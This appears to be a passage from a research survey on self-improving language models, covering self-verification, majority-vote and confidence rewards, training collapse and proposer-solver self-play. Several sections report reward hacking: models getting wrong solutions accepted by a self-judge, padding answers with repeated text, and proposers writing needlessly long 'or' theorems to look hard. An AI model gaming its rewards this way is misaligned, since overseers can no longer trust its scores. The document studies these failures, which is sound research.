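After training, the student checks answers without reference solutions or keys. Wu and Raghunathan tested it on new problems that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, solved less than 20% of the time. In 20 rounds of checking and revising, Qwen3-8B reached 20.6% accuracy with an untrained checker and 27.4% with the trained one. A model four times larger reached 17.8% without a checker. On a set of science questions that Qwen3-8B had almost never answered correctly, the trained checker raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, compared with 2.1% for an untrained checker.

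The untrained checker's scores kept rising each round while accuracy stayed flat. The revisions made wrong solutions look more plausible, so the checker scored them higher. The trained checker's scores followed accuracy much more closely.

Wu and Raghunathan also ran a test much like the placebo studies. They gave the model accurate verdicts throughout and varied only the criticism. An untrained checker's criticism added 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained checker's added another 3.2. Revision also outperformed fresh attempts that used the same amount of compute. These findings differ from those for code repair, perhaps because the model was larger and a criticism can identify a faulty step in a long derivation, whereas a failed test shows only that the output is wrong.

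Finally, they made checking part of the model's training. They started from a version that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and trained it on whole cycles of checking and revising. With the model as its own untrained checker, its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, almost as much as with the trained checker (31.2%). This version used no reference solutions, but its reward still came from comparing the final answer with the answer key, although the summary by Wu and Raghunathan describes it as using no "oracle" anywhere. The experiment shows that self-criticism can help a model learn more from an answer key, but it does not show that self-criticism can replace the key.

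Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether a self-trained verifier escapes circularity or moves it elsewhere. Verification was not circular on the training problems, since the reference solutions and keys came from outside. It is less clear how far the verifier's skill extends, because the test problems were new but came from the same collections as the training problems. In fields with no reference solutions, its training would give no way to tell where its judgement fails.

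### When self-checking should work

Checking one's own answer should help most where the generation-verification gap is large. *Satisfiability* problems, like the earlier factoring example, are hard to solve but easy to check. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false", is met.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on such problems with five models. It removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model spoiled correct answers in more than 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, where answers are harder to check, Claude Haiku spoiled 13% and its accuracy fell slightly overall. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh attempts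 using the same amount of compute, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

A model that rereads its answer can find an arithmetic error or an unmet requirement, but it can't detect a false claim that came from its only source, such as a news report that named the wrong election winner. The check should also use a different method from the one that produced the answer. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation can expose a mistake that the model would make again if it repeated the same algebra.

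Someone still has to test whether a particular model's revisions fix more answers than they spoil. Zhang trained a simple program to predict, from a model's first response, whether a revision would help. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the program predicted it would help raised accuracy to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some of the records are incomplete. The program needed no answer key when it ran, but it had been trained on questions with known answers.

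## Training on the model's own votes, confidence and judgements

A model's assessments of its own work can also serve as training rewards. Training then carries the benefits and errors of those assessments over to other problems. Researchers call a reward *intrinsic* if it depends only on the model's own outputs or confidence. An intrinsic reward requires no answer key, so a self-improvement loop could use it on any problem that someone can write down.

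### Votes, confidence and scores

The most common intrinsic reward is a majority vote. The model attempts a problem n times, and the reward for an attempt y is

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common of the n answers, and 0 otherwise.

This works like STaR's filter, with the vote in place of the answer key. Suppose that of 16 attempts, six give the answer 12, four give 15, and the other six each give a unique answer. The attempts that gave 12 earn the reward. If the correct answer is 15, the vote wrongly rewards those six attempts and wrongly rejects the four that gave 15, but it rightly rejects the other six.

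Other intrinsic rewards measure confidence. The *entropy* of the model's probabilities q for the next word,

H = −Σ q log q,

measures how uncertain the model is. It is 0.69 when two words are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0 when one word is certain. A typical confidence reward is the average entropy over the T words of an attempt, with the sign reversed:

r(y) = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T.

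Some methods instead use the probability of the whole attempt, the product of the probabilities of its words. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from all being equal.

The model can also judge its own attempts. It reads each attempt with grading instructions and writes a score, which becomes the reward.

### What voting does to a single problem

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of repeatedly training a model on its own votes. They start from a training objective like InstructGPT's, the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but measure the divergence from the current policy.

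The best policy for this goal multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Attempts that agree with the vote have r = 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling. The others have r = 0, and their factor is 1. If the leading answer had probability p, its new probability is therefore

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

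With β = 1, a leading answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three full updates. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so this happens whether the leading answer is right or wrong. If the leading answer is wrong and the correct answer started at 0.30, the correct answer falls to about 0.03.

He and colleagues prove that p, the probability of the model's leading answer, approaches 1 under two assumptions. The leading answer must stay the same in every round, which is likely if the model makes enough attempts, and each update must raise that answer's probability. In the limit, the model always gives its original leading answer, with the same mix of explanations as before. They also prove that the gap between p and 1 shrinks geometrically, at a rate of e^(−1/β). That rate applies to full updates, but real training takes smaller steps, and p could in principle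 keep rising yet level off below 1.

Training on single problems mostly strengthened existing preferences. He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its top answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it.

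This is another example of sharpening. If training on each problem changed only the model's answers to that problem, accuracy could rise no higher than the share of problems on which the model's top answer was correct at the start.

### Early gains and later collapse

Majority-vote training can work very well at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared it with answer-key training by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and testing it on other competition problems. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched the best answer-key result.

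The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 competition problems. With the vote reward, accuracy on this set at first rose as fast as it did with an answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training with the key kept improving the model. The vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost every problem.

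The theorem about single problems doesn't predict that a model will give the same answer to every problem, but the reward allows it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if a model answers "0" to everything, every vote is unanimous and every attempt earns the maximum reward.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training when the model's performance peaks. The reward can't show when that happens because it keeps rising, so they would test the model on a small set of problems with known answers. That would preserve the gains, but it brings back some external feedback.

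He and colleagues then tested whether better settings or a different intrinsic reward would prevent the collapse. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on DAPO with five rewards and saw three kinds of failure:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually.
- With the probability of the whole attempt, answers became too short. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.35, while a hundred such words have one of 0.00003.
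- With two entropy-based rewards, the model repeated itself. These rewards average over the words of an attempt, and repeated text is easy to predict, so padding an answer with it raises the average.

Changing the training settings affected the timing of the decline but almost never prevented it. Even in the most stable setting found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

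He and colleagues also found that the collapse can help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more, and measuring this took less than a fifth of the computation of the full training. The measure still requires an answer key, though they describe it as needing no correct answers. They define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires knowing the correct answers.

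### Why a larger dataset can be more dangerous

With majority voting, He and colleagues found that more training data made the model less reliable, which is the opposite of its usual effect. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the vote reward rose while the answers got worse. Three repetitions with 32, 128 and 512 problems gave the same pattern.

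Small sets are therefore safer, and they suit *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. When a model trained on its own votes on 40 competition problems, its accuracy improved on those problems and on a separate competition, without a collapse.

He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, while a large one shifts its behaviour everywhere. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the model's leaning on problem i is

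zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is a tendency shared by all problems, such as a habit of answering "+", and λ is the strength of v's influence. At first, half the problems lean each way, so their effects on v nearly cancel, but random sampling leaves a slight imbalance. If v drifts towards "+", undecided problems produce more votes for "+", which push v further in that direction.

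Meanwhile, each problem is settling on its own answer, and a settled problem no longer amplifies the drift. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, so the drift has more time to take over. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance. G measures how much room the drift has to grow. With three attempts per problem, G falls to zero when the model starts out at least 79% sure of each answer, and no dataset size then causes a collapse.

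In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. It is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ freely. A better test used a small neural network that compared sums of digits. When Ding designed the network so that any shared push towards one answer cancelled out, it never collapsed. Restoring the shared push made it collapse, and a stronger push made it collapse more often.

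Ding also tried a simple remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding's theory has not been tested on a full language model. Its forecasts for the small network were right in only 71% of cases, and most of the errors underestimated the risk.

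### Why wrong votes can still help

Theory that treats each problem separately also fails to explain some of the successes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the most common of 64 answers to each problem was used. After training on its own votes with a method called TTRL, even its single answers were more accurate than that on average. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems where nearly all the initial votes were wrong still improved on other problems.

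*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by the way training combines updates. It adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems had wrong majority answers, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

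The errors largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions. Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and each contributes a change of length 1. With correct labels, these changes share a component of length 0.15, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for one model, and the shared components add up to about 38. If half the votes are wrong and each wrong vote adds an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the 128 errors add up to only about 11, the square root of 128. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 128 and overwhelm the useful signal.

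To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct verdicts on one set of attempts. They chose which verdicts to reverse either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. They then estimated how closely the expected update matched the one from an accurate answer key. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means that training pushes the model away from the correct update.

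| Verdicts reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 reflect sampling error, and the random figure for 30% comes without a margin of error. Still, the difference between the two cases is far too large to be noise. The same number of wrong verdicts did no lasting harm to the direction in one and reversed it in the other.

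Real majority votes behaved like the random errors. They gave the wrong verdict on 7.5% of attempts, and their agreement was 1.00. A self-certainty reward scored 0.90 because it favours confident-sounding text on every problem. These results fit Rad and colleagues' threshold, which also allows learning from noisy verdicts, but they also show that a low average error rate is not enough if the errors share a pattern.

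Training with the answer key still produced better results than training with the model's own votes. Wilson and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights for 20 steps with each reward. On MATH-500, the accuracy of its majority answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. Doubling the number of problems per batch in a separate test did not close the gap, so errors within a batch are probably not its main cause. Errors from successive steps pointed slightly in the same direction, and over nine steps they built up a little faster than random errors would.

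Wilson and colleagues' result is compatible with the collapses that He and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues studied the first 20 steps, when voting and answer-key training usually look alike, while collapse often takes hundreds of steps. Errors that cancel across one batch can still accumulate over time, and a larger batch cannot remove errors like the shared drift in Ding's model.

Training on a small dataset is probably safe partly because the model can learn only a limited amount from it. Small datasets seem to pose a problem for this account, since a model that trains on 32 problems for 600 steps meets the same wrong votes repeatedly. But the votes probably soon become unanimous, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce. The wrong answers then remain but stop affecting the rest of the model.

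### Which models can learn from their own votes

The effect of training on majority votes also depends on what the model knew beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested intrinsic rewards on Qwen and Llama models with 1,024 training problems. Under majority voting, only Qwen models with extra mathematical training improved, although a general Qwen model gained for a while on science questions before collapsing after 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

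The models also differed in how well they tolerated wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of error that voting would produce. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama's results got worse at 50%. Llama learned the wrong labels almost as easily as the right ones, and its explanations often failed to support its answers, even when the answers were correct.

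Rahman and colleagues then prepared a Llama model by training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. After this preparation, majority voting did improve its results on new problems. Voting did not bring this improvement when the model was prepared with only the final solutions to the same problems. The reasoning came with correct final answers, so the model had received outside information about good mathematics before it began to vote.

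A reward based on the reasoning may also help. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reward attempts whose intermediate steps consistently point towards their final answer. A Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% when trained with an answer key. But the model scored 47.0% before training, so neither reward had much room to show an advantage.

A few correct answers may help more than a better intrinsic reward. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that supplying the right answers for selected problems, mainly those where the model's vote was wrong, substantially reduced collapse. However, the comparisons used an answer key to identify the wrong votes, and a real training loop would have to guess which ones they were.

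### Models that grade their own answers

Voting only works on answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most advice. A judge can score these as well. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B both write answers and grade them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces this kind of grading prompt, which awards up to five points, including one for relevance and another for covering a substantial part of the question.

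Yuan and colleagues used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The new model wrote and graded the next round of answers. After three rounds, the model outscored Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on a leaderboard for following instructions, and it had also become a better judge.

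The judge's improvement matters because a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy it trains. But the leaderboard also uses a language model to compare answers, so part of the gain could come from writing in a style that such judges rate highly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the approach did poorly in mathematics, where style matters less, and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead. Another successor adds a stage in which the model judges its own judgements.

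*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simplified version in which the self-reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability, which makes it a confidence reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, with β = 1, squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, so the answer that was already most likely becomes more likely. Guarantees for this reward don't show that a model's written grades are reliable.

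Self-judgement is more likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method known as RLSR. The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. A frozen copy of the model judged the solutions.

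Simonds and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its self-assigned reward rose while its real performance got worse. The researchers detected this with a program that checked the arithmetic. With the fourth and most explicit set, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when the program evaluated its solutions. The judge's verdicts were internal to the loop, but the researchers had an external check when they developed the judge's instructions.

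He and colleagues got similar results on Countdown. A model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, while a base model succeeded with only one. They call self-verification an external reward because checking a solution is a separate task from finding one, and an easier one. By the definition used here it is intrinsic, since the model itself checks the arithmetic, though it does this more reliably than it finds solutions.

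RLSR also worked on integration, where one can check an answer by differentiating it. On simple problems, the judge rejected about 10% of correct solutions and accepted about 10% of incorrect ones, for an index of roughly 0.8, although false acceptances became more common over time. When the same model also wrote the practice problems, its score on an MIT qualifying exam rose by 8% to 43%, then levelled off. This is a small difference because the exam has only 20 questions. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge caused the plateau.

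A different model improved more with a separate judge, GPT-4o. Its exam score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored 42%. A judge can therefore provide useful feedback even when it is worse at solving problems than the model it trains.

### Gains from random rewards

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward gave the model any information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one that was effectively a coin toss for each attempt. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

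| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, though it did nearly as well as an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model, so their early gains are weaker evidence for voting than they appear. Random rewards also helped only certain models. They did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse.

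Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised that share to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, a shift to 90% would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points, so the shift to code probably explains only part of the gain.

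It is less clear why random rewards encourage the habit. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a limit on how much one update can change the model's probabilities. They argue that it favours behaviour that is already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the objection as being that the effect of clipping is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

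Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones produced small, unstable gains at best.

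*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly made problems too, so memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation. The paper compared two versions of an OLMo model, saved just before and just after the start of a training stage with more task-focused data. Both versions then trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. In one comparison, the best of 16 runs took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier version never got above 9.5%. The difference must come from what the models had already learned.

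A slightly later version could improve even when trained on meaningless problems. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently prompted useful habits that chance rewards could strengthen.

Votes still carry information. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from votes closely matched those from an answer key, while updates from random rewards bore almost no relation to them. A fair test of an intrinsic reward should therefore compare it with a random one on the same model and average over many runs. The later OLMo version's best run gained 66.5 points, but its average gain in the same comparison was only 4.5. Choosing the best run requires a test with known answers, which supplies the outside feedback that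 the random reward lacked.

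## Self-made tasks and recycled training data

A model that trains on its own votes doesn't need an answer key, but it still needs problems to attempt. Some systems generate these themselves, using a *proposer* to write problems and a *solver* to answer them. The same language model usually plays both roles. In principle, self-play could supply suitable problems for as long as the solver keeps improving.

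### Programming tasks that a computer checks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles. Each task starts from a Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing:

- **The output.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the result.
- **The input.** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
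- **The program.** The solver sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program. The program must also work on pairs the solver has not seen.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that converts a list to a set and then sorts it, and chooses [5, 5, 1] as the input. A *code executor*, software that runs programs, returns [1, 5]. Dropping the duplicate was a bug in the original sorting example, but [1, 5] is correct here because the task is to predict what this program returns. Since the executor supplies the answer, the proposer can pose a question without working out the answer first.

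The executor also rejects tasks whose programs raise errors, use certain risky software packages, or return different outputs when run twice.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's average success rate on the task:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. It is zero for trivial and impossible tasks.

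This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on code. A version with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written problems.

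Learning to pose better tasks contributed little to the improvement. Zhao and colleagues trained a general Qwen model that initially scored 39.8%. Its score rose to 46.8% when they also trained the proposer, which poses the tasks, and to 45.4% when they did not. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on tasks with reliable answers.

### Votes in place of the executor

An executor can't run a mathematics question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with majority votes. They started with two copies of a base model, one as proposer and one as solver, and repeated three steps:

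1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share a of the answers agree with the most common one, the proposer earns 1 − 2|a − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those where between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
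3. The solver trains on these questions, with the most common answer as the *label*, the answer that training treats as correct.

To find out how many labels were right, Huang and colleagues compared samples of them with answers from GPT-4o and, separately, from Gemini. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights:

| Round | Average score on mathematics tests | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini |
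|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5% | – | 42% |

The two checking models give different estimates of label accuracy, but both show a steep decline. The questions were also getting harder. The round 1 solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of round 1 questions but only 47% of round 3 questions.

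The proposer's reward contributes to the decline in label accuracy because it is highest when the solver's answers are split, which is also when a vote is least reliable. An ambiguous question can split the vote just as a hard one can. Absolute Zero's proposer also gets a higher reward for harder tasks, but the answers stay correct because the executor computes them.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why R-Zero got worse. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked in round 1, when 71% of its labels matched Gemini's answers, while the larger model kept improving until only 49% matched. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also makes its answers less varied and strengthens its biases.

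R-Zero's early gains were real, however. In one comparison, it outscored Absolute Zero on mathematics by 1.0 to 3.5 points with all four models tested. But R-Zero had trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison doesn't directly test majority votes against a code executor as sources of feedback. It also used R-Zero's third round of training, before its performance fell.

Results were worse when one model served as both proposer and solver. Label accuracy in round 1 was 63% instead of 71%, and the model's score declined from round 2 onwards. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its proposer can't pass its own errors to the solver as answers.

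### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in both papers' titles means that nobody supplies training problems or answers, but the training still uses a great deal of outside information.

The largest source is the base model, which learned from text that people wrote. Its earlier training strongly affects the results. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues chose Llama models that had received extra training, because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning did little for ordinary Llama models.

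People chose the types of task, the reward formulas and the prompts for both R-Zero and Absolute Zero. R-Zero's model, for example, is prompted to write competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Absolute Zero also gets external feedback each time its Python executor runs a program. Tests with known answers were needed to show that R-Zero peaked in its third round.

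*LongZero* (2026), which applies the approach to long documents, traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero. That description fits AlphaGo Zero better because it started with random weights and the rules of Go, whereas these language models are already trained on much of what people have written about mathematics and programming. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the approach to agents that search for information. These agents need no prepared questions, but each search can bring in outside facts.

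### Deciding which tasks enter training

Absolute Zero's executor both rejects faulty tasks and scores answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated these functions to find out which one keeps training stable. They call the filter on tasks a *data gate*. Their model, with 4 billion weights, wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. They varied three parts of the loop:

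- **The gate.** When it is on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response in a readable format gets in.
- **The solver's reward.** An answer earns a reward either for matching the executor's output or for agreeing with the model's other answers. In the second case, the reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree.
- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. The standard for failure is either the executor's output or the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.

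These choices allow eight combinations, of which Pu and colleagues ran seven. They repeated the experiment in a much simpler programming language and tested each model on new problems in the language it had trained on.

| Gate | Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Executor | Executor | 71% | 61% |
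| On | Executor | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Executor | Executor | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Executor | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Executor | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every model trained with the gate improved, and every model trained without it ended below 1%. The reward made little difference to either result.

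The models trained on agreement collapsed much as models do when they vote on fixed problems. Within about 200 steps, agreement was close to 100% and accuracy close to zero. Ambiguous tasks received higher rewards than good tasks because they were the easiest to agree on, so low rewards did not limit the influence of bad tasks.

The executor-based rewards failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly can't predict the order, so its reward depends partly on luck. This explains why learning would stop, but it is less clear why accuracy fell so far below its starting point.

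The simpler language helps distinguish these explanations. It has 15 operations and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is −5. With no ambiguous outputs to exploit, the solvers trained on the executor's verdicts stayed near their starting level even without a gate. The solvers trained on agreement still got worse, so ambiguous outputs can't be the only cause of their collapse.

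Each score in the simpler language comes from 150 test problems and has a margin of error of about 8 points. The falls to 38% and 18% are therefore clear, but the gains with the gate are less certain.

### When better tasks speed up the collapse

Pu and colleagues also found what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement rather than correctness, giving the proposer access to the executor made the Python model collapse faster. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

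The effect may not be general. In the simpler language, the model whose proposer used the executor ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other model. Better tasks cannot replace a sound reward, but these results are only weak evidence that better tasks usually do harm.

### How much the gate can leak

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the faulty tasks through the gate, and neither role's reward used the executor. Accuracy on Python outputs was 67.4% when no faulty tasks got through, 66.8% when 5% did, 65.1% at 20% and 0.4% at 40%.

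Trouble appeared in training much earlier. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 16 to 44 points, while its test score barely changed. Scores on a broader set of tests were slow to reflect the problem. With a 40% leak, they still averaged 33%, slightly above where they had started.

A gate that admits every good task and 40% of the bad ones has a Youden's index of 0.6, well above the threshold of zero that Rad and colleagues found for noisy verdicts. But their theory assumes a fixed set of problems. In self-play, bad tasks also affect what the proposer writes next, so errors can lead to more errors.

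In another test, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. At step 500 the model scored 48%, compared with 69% for a model whose gate stayed strict. Yet a model whose gate leaked 5% from the start had scored 67%. That is hard to explain unless results vary considerably between runs, so the exact point at which a leak becomes dangerous is uncertain.

The main finding is that a strict gate can keep training stable even when both roles' rewards ignore the executor. But the gate runs every program, so the models still received outside feedback about which tasks had a definite answer, though not about what the answer was. The experiment therefore shows that outside feedback can be effective when it selects tasks instead of scoring answers, but not that a loop can work without outside feedback.

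The runs, which were at most 700 steps long, also do not show how long the stability lasts or whether larger models would behave the same way. Even in their most stable setting, He and colleagues saw majority-vote training on fixed problems collapse at around 1,000 steps. A strict gate might prevent that collapse or only postpone it.

A model can also stop improving even when training is stable. With the gate on and both rewards based on the executor, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, then improved more slowly by practising on old tasks, and stalled after about step 440. By the end of the strictly gated run without executor-based rewards, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool. Admitting some faulty tasks did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

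### Theorems that are provable but useless

A gate can confirm that a task has a definite answer, but not that the task is worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using the proof checker Lean. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the model had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one for practice.

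The solver received a reward when Lean accepted its proof. The proposer received no reward for a theorem that the solver never proved or that was among the easiest 30% in the batch. For the remaining theorems, the proposer's reward was higher when the solver succeeded less often.

With only this reward, the proposer eventually wrote long theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had such conclusions, compared with over 80% of the invented ones, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, so adding complicated alternatives can make an easy theorem look hard. This probably lowered the solver's success rate without teaching it much mathematics.

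Lean's verdicts were correct throughout. The solver had more provable theorems to practise on than in the full system, but practising on them helped it less with the theorems that Bailey and colleagues wanted to prove.

The remedy was a *Guide*, a copy of the original model that scored each invented theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. The proposer's reward was multiplied by this score. The Guide kept the theorems short. According to a fitted curve, it also raised the share of targets the system would eventually prove from 65.5% to 67.1%. That gain is small, since the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data go into the fit.

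Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. When it had neither the targets nor the Guide, the proposer wrote many hard, provable theorems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Freezing the proposer avoided the bad theorems, but the solver soon mastered every theorem the proposer could pose.

The full system also proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model, although the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem and had not been trained on them. Self-play can extend what a small model is able to prove.

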